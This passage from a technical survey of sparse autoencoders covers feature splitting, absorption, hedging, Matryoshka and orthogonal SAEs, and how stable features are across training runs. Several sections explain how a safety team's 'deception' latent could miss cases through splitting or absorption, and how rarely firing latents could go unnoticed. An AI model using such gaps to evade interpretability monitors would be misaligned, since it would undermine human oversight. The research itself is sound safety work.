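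A third latent becomes useful when the strengths vary. Suppose a text has a value of 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "cat". The combined latent's best fit is 0.75 for each, which leaves a squared error of 0.125, while separate latents for "pet" and "cat" fit both values exactly. So the broad latent is more likely to remain if the model's variables change independently and the SAE can use enough latents on each text.

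*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a related condition mathematically. Training reliably keeps two variables separate when each can take its full range of values even if the other is off. "Cat" and "pet" fail this condition because a text can't be about cats without being about pets.

Splitting can also happen when there seem to be no subtypes. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Completing them correctly requires information about whether the missing name came first or second, which is a single binary variable. SAEs trained on this task split that variable into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences, and these groups mostly didn't overlap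 and had no clear meaning.

They reproduced the effect with artificial data consisting of two clouds of random points. An SAE with enough suitably randomised latents reached a lower loss than the ideal SAE with one latent per cloud. This held for any strength of the sparsity penalty, even with unlimited data. They add that the split isn't necessarily a failure, because the yes-or-no variable may not belong to the best sparse description of the model's state. But researchers hoped to list the variables the model uses, and this result suggests that the best sparse description can be a different list. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise warns that narrower latents may improve the training objective without recovering additional features.

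### When splitting loses information

Splitting does little harm if a reader can still recover the broad concept. For example, the three base64 latents together cover what the single one covered, so anyone who knows all three can treat them as one. Splitting does no harm if the broad latent stays in the dictionary alongside the narrower ones.

Feature splitting becomes a problem when the broad latent disappears and nobody knows the full set of replacements. For example, a safety team might raise an alarm whenever a "deception" latent fires. A larger dictionary might replace that latent with separate ones for deception in novels, phishing emails and card games. The team would then need to watch all of them, including any that nobody has labelled. Feature absorption, in which the broad latent remains but fails to fire on some of its cases, can be even harder to notice.

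### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues say the right list of features would have to be canonical, which they define as unique, complete and atomic. A list is atomic if none of its features breaks down into smaller ones.

Stitching tests a smaller SAE's completeness by moving latents into it from a larger SAE. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. This kind is called a reconstruction latent, and it replaces the similar latents in the smaller SAE instead of being added to them.

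Trying every combination would take too much computation, so latents were sorted by cosine similarity to their nearest match in the smaller dictionary. In GPT-2 small, latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and those with closer matches tended to raise it. The cut-off is a rule of thumb and had to be lowered to 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

One study trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE's error was 3.29 where this latent fired and 2.70 elsewhere. That gap was twice as large as the bigger SAE's. Chance differences between training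 runs explain little of the mismatch between dictionaries, since SAEs of equal width matched on 94% of their latents.

Small dictionaries therefore miss some information and represent some of it too coarsely. The experiment doesn't show whether a large enough dictionary would be complete. Doubling the width from 49,152 to 98,304 still lowered the error from 1.21 to 1.14, so the widest dictionary had not reached a limit. Stitching measures only reconstruction, so a novel latent may not be a feature.

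Replacing latents with their counterparts from a larger SAE almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some replacements closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE, as a latent for blue squares would match separate latents for "blue" and "square".

### Breaking latents into meta-latents

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of another SAE's latents. The meta-SAE is trained to reconstruct each decoder direction from a few directions of its own, called meta-latents. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary.

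The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. In a larger test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick the matching latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

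The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on the model's activations. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction worsened only slightly. This supports their view that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents from small ones.

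There is good evidence that these latents have parts, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein. A model that recalls facts about Einstein may well need a variable for him, even if its direction partly overlaps with those for scientists and Germany. The multiple-choice test was also fairly easy, because the four wrong answers were random latents. Finally, the meta-SAE is also trained to favor sparse descriptions, so there is no more reason to consider its parts atomic than to consider the original latents atomic.

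Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete dictionary of atomic features, and recommend choosing a width to suit the task. They note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether a canonical list of features exists.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues assume the opposite, that a model's representations are built from a fixed set of atomic features, and work out which features SAEs of different sizes should recover. Their main result, which they call the recovery principle, is that a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature will recover the most common ones, and larger dictionaries will keep those and add rarer ones.

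The proof needs several conditions:

- **Exact sparse structure.** Every representation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, with nothing left over. The directions are distinct enough that the sum determines which of them went into it.
- **Rich combinations.** Features occur in many combinations and with varying strengths. If two of them always appeared together, no method could separate them.
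- **Well-chosen sparsity.** The SAE can use K latents on each input, and its training gets reasonably close to the best possible reconstruction.

They illustrate this with a person inventing words to describe the view from a window. If a tree and a sidewalk usually appear together, a word like "sidewalktree" saves effort. But describing a tree alone then takes "sidewalktree" plus a second word that means "no sidewalk". If the scenes vary enough, the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

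Formally, number the atomic features from most to least common and let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active. A dictionary of m latents is guaranteed to recover feature i if

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The right-hand side adds up the frequencies of all the features ranked below m, so a feature must be common compared with everything that doesn't fit in the dictionary.

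The guarantee is fairly weak. If frequencies fall as 1/rank², the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of the width. Increasing the width 256-fold, from 512 latents to 131,072, would then increase that number 16-fold. In simulations with known features, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered a much larger share of them than the theorem guarantees.

A separate theorem covers families of features, such as pets and cats, where the narrow feature never occurs without the broad one. A large enough dictionary should then have a latent for each feature that fires on the same inputs, although the latent's direction may differ from the feature's true direction.

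### Tests on text-embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on two text-embedding models, Nvidia's Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. These models turn a whole text into a single vector, for uses such as search. The researchers trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the vectors of about 90 million texts.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. At a width of 4,096, 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron latents had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. At most widths, more common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

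Match rates were lower at other widths. At a width of 32,768, only 48% of the Gemini latents and 39% of the Nemotron latents had a match in both larger dictionaries. Part of the shortfall comes from differences between training runs, since two Gemini dictionaries of this width that differed only in their random seed matched on 54% of their latents.

Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share many latents. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on five text collections, some of which overlapped, and found that pairs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Those directions matched at most 15% of the time, and usually about 1%. The SAEs are clearly more stable, but principal components are known to shift with the data, so the baseline is not very demanding.

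The most distinctive prediction is that broad latents lost through splitting will return in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that detect the first letters of a word. The table follows the latent closest to "starts with a" in the Gemini dictionaries and gives the share of words with each beginning on which it fired:

| Width | Active latents per text | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
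|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those words instead, and no latent covered the whole family. At 131,072, the dictionary had both the narrow latents and a general one. Across the letter prefixes, place names and species tested, average detection was best at one of the two largest widths for both broad and narrow categories.

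The return of the "a" latent is weak evidence that width alone brings lost latents back, because the largest dictionary also used four times as many active latents. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use 128 latents per text, the dip disappeared. This supports their suggestion that splitting mostly comes from allowing too few active latents, but it doesn't cleanly test the claim about width.

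Using more active latents also made at least one result worse. With 128 active latents instead of 32, the share of Gemini latents at width 4,096 that persisted fell from 73% to 59%. Nobody knows in advance how many active latents are right for a real model.

### How far the two papers disagree

The stitching results fit the recovery principle well. If larger dictionaries add rarer features, they should contain latents that smaller ones lack, and Leask and colleagues found such latents. The 2026 persistence figures are also compatible with a lot of instability. Even at the favourable width of 4,096, more than a quarter of the latents had no match in at least one larger dictionary.

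The main disagreement is whether large dictionaries contain atomic features or combinations. Much of it depends on whether the model's variables are simply on or off, or vary in strength. In the example of the blue square, colour and shape are either on or off, so a single latent can represent the combination perfectly. Peng and colleagues assume that strengths vary too much for a single latent to do this. Real models may contain both kinds of variable. Makelov and colleagues, for example, expect the variables in their sentence task to behave as on/off variables.

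Sparsity may also explain some of the difference. The GPT-2 dictionaries used between 35 and 44 active latents per token at every width, so the wider SAEs may have used their extra latents for combinations because they could not activate more latents at once. In the Gemini dictionaries, the directions for prefixes starting with "a" had a median cosine similarity of 0.14 at width 32,768 and 0.01 at width 131,072, which suggests that they no longer shared a common part. The larger dictionary again had more active latents. Training a meta-SAE on the larger dictionary would test more directly whether its latents are atomic.

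It's also unclear how well the 2026 results carry over to a language model's residual stream, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next step. An embedding is the model's final output, with no later layers to use it, so these tests can't show whether a language model computes with the features an SAE finds.

A latent can also reappear without being a feature of the model. Makelov and colleagues found that the meaningless fragments of their yes-or-no variable were more similar across random seeds and training datasets than chance would predict. The training objective can evidently produce some of the same artefacts repeatedly.

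Even if the recovery principle is right, it only partly helps someone who wants a complete list of features. Dictionaries would find common features first and rare ones last, and a behaviour that worries a safety inspector could depend on a feature that is almost never active in the SAE's training data. The inspector couldn't use the theory to work out how many features there are, or how wide a dictionary would have to be to include the rare one.

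## Feature absorption and other distortions caused by sparsity

In feature absorption, a broad latent stays in the dictionary but stops firing on cases where narrower latents fire instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption*, a study of how SAEs represent the first letter of a word.

### The first-letter experiment

First letters are a convenient test because every word has a known answer. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to name. They recorded the residual stream at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing.

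They then looked for the same information in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. Usually one or two latents clearly stood out, but no SAE matched the probes' performance. In sparser SAEs, these latents tended to have high precision (most words they fired on did start with the letter) and low recall (they missed many other words that did). In less sparse SAEs, they tended to have low precision and high recall.

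For example, in a layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't activate on the word "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 activates instead, and it responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

To find out which latent supplied the first letter, the researchers set latents to zero and measured how far the model's preference for the right letter fell. Zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on "short". This latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction to the residual stream. When the researchers removed the S direction from latent 1085, zeroing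 the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the latent for "short" also carries the information that the word starts with S, and the model uses that information.

### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a measurement, the absorption rate, which they calculate for each letter in four steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents with a sparse probe, adding another latent as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l", from counting as absorption.
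2. Collect the words on which all the main latents are silent, although the linear probe classifies the word correctly.
3. On each of these words, estimate the effect of zeroing each latent on the score for the right letter minus the average score for the other 25. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect beats the runner-up by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
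4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the linear probe classified correctly.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate rose with width and with sparsity, and showed no clear pattern across layers. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) measured a very high rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

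The measurement probably underestimates the problem. It misses words where several latents share the absorbed direction, and words where the main latent fires, but too weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so zeroing latents at the word itself has little effect.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. The cosine similarity threshold is lenient, because two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. Most of the evidence that a word is absorbed therefore comes from the effect of zeroing the latent.

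### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" (the parent) with the direction (1, 0) and "is the word short" (the child) with (0, 1). The child never occurs without the parent. The parent is on alone for 8% of tokens, and both are on for 2%. An SAE with two latents can represent this in two ways:

| Tokens | Activation | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
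| Parent alone (8%) | (1, 0) | Parent latent fires | Parent latent fires |
| Parent and child (2%) | (1, 1) | Both latents fire | Child latent fires |
| Neither (90%) | (0, 0) | None | None |
| Average active latents | | 0.08 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 |

Absorption changes the child latent's decoder direction from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and the parent latent's encoder weights from (1, 0) to (1, −1). On the word "short", the parent latent then computes 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off, while the child latent outputs (1, 1) by itself. Both versions of the SAE reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the one with absorption uses 17% fewer active latents.

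Chanin and colleagues prove a gradual version of this. They let a number δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with encoder weights (1, −δ) for the parent latent and a decoder direction of (δ, 1) for the child latent. When both features are on, the parent latent has the value 1 − δ, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,(1,0) + (\delta,1) = (1,1)$$

for every δ. The average total activation, which the sparsity penalty multiplies by λ, is

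$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{parent alone}} = 0.12 - 0.02\,\delta$$

Any increase in δ lowers the loss, so training can slide smoothly from separate latents all the way to absorption.

The proof allows the child latent's direction to be longer than 1, which most SAEs prevent or penalise. Correcting for this raises the total at full absorption to 0.08 + 0.02 × √2, or about 0.108. That is still less than 0.12, so the conclusion holds.

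The argument depends on the hierarchy, because if the child often occurred without the parent, the child latent would add a parent direction that wasn't there. In simulations with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them when they were independent and showed absorption when one occurred only alongside another. An imperfect hierarchy can also cause absorption. When the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time, the parent latent still fired on tokens with both, but at 0.67 instead of 1. The researchers call this partial absorption, and they also saw it with a strict hierarchy when the parent's strength varied.

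Ordinary concepts often form hierarchies like this. A comma is always a punctuation mark, and Lily is always a female name. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

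### Consequences for monitoring

The passages on which a latent fires can't reveal absorption, because they exclude the cases where it fails to fire. If a latent fires on a hundred S-words and nothing else, "words starting with S" looks like an excellent description, even if the latent misses other S-words. An auto-interpretability judge could notice the gap only if the test passages include one of the missed words.

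A safety team that relies on a "deception" latent would have the same problem. If the dictionary also has a latent for forged invoices that has absorbed the deception direction, the deception latent will not activate on texts about forged invoices. The invoice latent still carries the information, but the team would not know to look there. Chanin and colleagues name deceptive behaviour and bias as areas where such gaps would matter most.

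Researchers could measure the gaps for first letters because they had complete labels and a good probe. Nobody has a complete list of the forms deception can take, and a team with a reliable probe for deception could use it instead of a sparse autoencoder.

The team could also search the dictionary for latents whose directions contain some of the deception direction. For the letter S, this would have flagged latent 1085, whose similarity of 0.12 is nearly six times the typical value for random directions. But related concepts can have similar directions for harmless reasons, so someone would have to check the results by hand. Chanin and colleagues also suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder may be a sign of absorption, because absorption changes the encoder of the parent latent and the decoder of the child latent.

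### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem. When a dictionary has no latent for a feature, the latents for correlated features pick up part of it.

With the same parent and child but only one latent, the direction (1, 0) reconstructs the parent perfectly and misses the child on 2% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.020. The best direction is about (0.97, 0.23), which lowers the error to 0.015. It reconstructs tokens with the parent alone slightly worse and tokens with both much better. A single-latent SAE trained on similar data also learned a mixture, with the child's share about a quarter of the parent's.

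Hedging comes from the reconstruction error. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix it in this example, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same tokens as a pure one would. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent includes a negative component of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty doesn't help there either. A stronger penalty can help when two features are positively correlated but each sometimes occurs alone.

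To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents learned, the old latents' decoder directions should lose those parts. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with a copy of the SAE that had the same extra training but no new latents. They also subtracted the movement along random directions.

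On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse at widths of 4,096 latents and below, but it never fell to zero at any width tested, from 128 to 65,536. In one case, a single added latent came to detect links to stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used for several kinds of links, including stylesheet links.

Changing the width therefore reduces one distortion but increases the other. Hedging may be harder to spot in a latent's activations than absorption, because it mixes small amounts of many other features into the latent instead of stopping it from activating on specific inputs where its feature is present.

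### Too few or too many active latents

An SAE can learn the wrong features if it can't use enough latents at once, even when it has enough latents for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on artificial data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

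The trained SAE, which learned mixtures of features, reconstructed the data better than an SAE built from the true features. At an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the SAE with the true features. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error at equal L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. In a smaller simulation, they started an SAE at the correct solution, and setting its L0 to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2 was enough to corrupt the latents. Starting with too high an L0 and lowering it to the correct value during training worked well, but starting too low left many latents wrong even after they raised L0 to the correct value.

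The cause resembles hedging. When a feature's own latent can't fire, latents for correlated features partly compensate. Most pairs of topics rarely occur together, so negative correlations can produce strange results. One example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, but mixing can be detected without labels because latents that share parts of the same features point in more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probes also performed best at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

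The figure of 200 is a rough estimate. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range, and the researchers say their method is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. A single L0 may not suit the whole dictionary either, because at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others not often enough.

The first-letter experiments point to a lower L0. In Gemma Scope, the first-letter latents were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. These experiments used different SAEs, and the best L0 also varied by letter. The disagreement suggests that the right L0 may depend on which features a researcher cares about.

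### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls. It trains several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. Apart from an extra term that revives dead latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2$$

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, and 𝓜 is the list of sizes. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. In these SAEs a BatchTopK rule keeps the latents sparse, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.

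The earlier example of a parent and child shows why this works. Suppose the parent latent is in a small inner dictionary and the child latent is in the larger outer one. The inner dictionary then has to reconstruct the word "short" without the child latent. If the parent latent is inactive on that word, the inner reconstruction is (0, 0) instead of (1, 0), and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. Averaged over all tokens, this adds 0.02 to the loss. In a version with a sparsity penalty and λ = 0.1, absorption would reduce the total penalty across the two dictionaries by only 0.004, so training keeps the parent latent active.

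At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a latent that activated on female words, including "Lily" and "Sue", and also had separate latents for those names.

The drawbacks look modest. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. When the researchers spliced its reconstructions into the model, the model's predictions were about as good as with BatchTopK, at least at higher L0. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption results from a short-sighted training objective and is not a fundamental limit of SAEs.

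*Feature Hedging* identifies a less visible problem, which is that the inner dictionaries hedge because they are narrow. In the example, an inner dictionary with a single latent would do best with the mixed direction (0.97, 0.23) rather than the true parent direction. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two distortions by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. For one artificial dataset, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the errors nearly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing and reduced splitting, while absorption stayed low. But they show that no single weight balances every family of features.

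Results from other groups are more mixed. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an average absorption score of 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs, with a spread of 0.16, so the rate isn't close to zero in every setting. Lower absorption doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the right directions. In Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs recovered less than 10% of the known directions, even with the correct width and L0. The features in that test were independent, so the nested design had no absorption to prevent.

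### Orthogonal SAEs

Absorption makes decoder directions more alike, so *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for similar directions. In the example, the parent direction (1, 0) and the child direction (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Absorption changes the child latent's direction to (1, 1), which raises the similarity to 0.71. To compute the penalty, OrtSAE finds the most similar other latent for each latent and squares their cosine similarity. To save computation, each training step randomly divides the dictionary into groups of 8,192 latents and compares latents only within their group.

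On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 70, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% compared with BatchTopK. The researchers also compared four architectures on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and of Llama 3 8B, again at an L0 of 70:

| Architecture | Absorption, Gemma | Explained variance, Gemma | Absorption, Llama | Explained variance, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.371 | 0.784 | 0.490 | 0.704 |
| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.148 | 0.769 |
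| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 0.811 | 0.022 | 0.722 |
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 0.836 | 0.070 | 0.762 |

Matryoshka SAEs have the least absorption on both models, but on Llama they explain almost 5 percentage points less of the variance than BatchTopK. OrtSAE's explained variance is less than 1 point below BatchTopK's, and it removes about half of the absorption. ReLU SAEs do worst on both measures, so the trade-off between absorption and explained variance appears only among the newer designs.

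OrtSAE's penalty may miss much of the absorption because real overlaps can be small. Latent 1085 had a similarity of 0.12 with the S probe. If its overlap with the main S latent was about as small, the penalty would be only about 0.014, compared with 0.5 in the example. The penalty is also the same whether two directions are similar because of absorption or because the model represents related concepts similarly. In the second case, OrtSAE will push apart directions that should stay close.

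*C²R* (2026) criticises OrtSAE for applying the same penalty regardless of how strongly latents fire, which may destroy latents for rare features too early. C²R's penalty depends on both the activations and the directions, and combining it with OrtSAE improved the results further.

All these comparisons rely heavily on the first-letter spelling task. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, also uses it to measure absorption and splitting. The task has clear answers, but a method that fixes absorption for 26 letters may do less well on concepts with vaguer boundaries or deeper hierarchies.

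### More training data

Training on more data did not reliably reduce absorption in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether absorption is a symptom of too little training and so easier to fix. The paper compared four architectures on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens of activations. SAEs trained on less data often scored better than those trained on the full 500 million.

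This result is unsurprising given the derivation above, which shows that separate latents have a higher loss than absorption even with unlimited data. More data therefore won't make the SAE learn separate latents. It may make absorption easier, because an SAE needs enough examples of a word like "short" to learn a latent for it, and that latent can then encode the word's first letter in place of the first-letter latent.

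## Whether separate training runs find the same features

Another way to test an SAE's dictionary is to train a second SAE with the same data and settings but a different seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. If the first SAE recovered the language model's own list of features, the second should recover the same list.

### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no meaningful order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers pair them by cosine similarity, usually one to one. Pairing the most similar latents first can give a low average similarity. Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for an average of 0.5. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives an average of 0.8. The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the pairing with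 the highest average.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time, and called the others orphans.

Two TopK SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared only 42% of their latents. Each had about 32,000 latents, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. After seven more SAEs were trained on Pythia, on average about 35% of the latents in each SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

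Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs fell with wider dictionaries or more active latents and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs. These differences help explain why Leask and colleagues matched 94% of latents on GPT-2, since earlier studies with such high figures used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries.

Orphans had lower auto-interpretability scores on average, but many were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on word fragments, often in foreign languages. A researcher with only the second dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that the citation latent existed.

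Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary should be read as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a universal list of the features a model uses.

### A more favourable measurement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think this is too pessimistic. They measure the average similarity over the best one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries with n latents each:

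$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\text{pairings}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\cos(a_i, b_{\text{partner}(i)})|$$

For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M, average consistency between training runs reached about 0.80. The settings were chosen to maximize consistency, so untuned SAEs would probably score lower.

An average similarity of 0.80 is possible even when many latents lack a close match. For example, the average would be about 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest had 0.33. Consistency also depended heavily on how often a latent fired. Latents in the rarest group, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those in the most common group.

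SAE dictionaries can capture the true features and still have low consistency across training runs. In an artificial test with 80 known features, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents. The latents that best matched the 80 features had an average similarity of 0.95 with them, but the consistency between dictionaries was only 0.77. Each run had found the features, but the spare latents differed from run to run.

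### How often a latent reappears

With only two runs, a researcher can't tell whether an orphan is a fluke or something that half of all runs would find. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated a reappearance probability for every latent:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a latent of similarity} \ge 0.7}{\text{number of other SAEs}}$$

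This matching rule uses only decoder directions and lets several latents match the same partner, but one-to-one matching gave almost identical results. The average probability that a latent reappeared in another run was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

The type of SAE made a large difference:

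| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The most stable SAEs explained the least variance. Song and colleagues found the opposite stability ranking on Pythia, with TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs. Their ReLU SAEs had more latents that rarely fired, which lowered their average consistency, so the ranking may depend on training settings as well as architecture.

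Unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Typical examples fired on words starting with "Tro" or "wr". Stable latents more often responded to phrases, such as "so as to", or to groups of words with related meanings. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

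To test how much unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero and measured the effect on explained variance and the model's loss. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44%. Removing the unstable latents still barely changed the explained variance and raised the loss only modestly, while removing far fewer stable latents did much more harm.

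These results are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that fires only on requests for malware would barely change the average loss, however important it was for those requests. The experiment shows that most of an SAE's reconstruction doesn't depend on the seed, but an inspector may still need to examine the unstable latents.

### Basis ambiguity

Two dictionaries can disagree about every direction and still describe the same part of the activation space. Consider the point (2, 1) in a plane. With the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), its coordinates are 2 and 1. With the perpendicular axes (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), they are 2.2 and 0.4, because

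$$2.2\,(0.8,\,0.6) + 0.4\,(0.6,\,-0.8) = (2,\,1)$$

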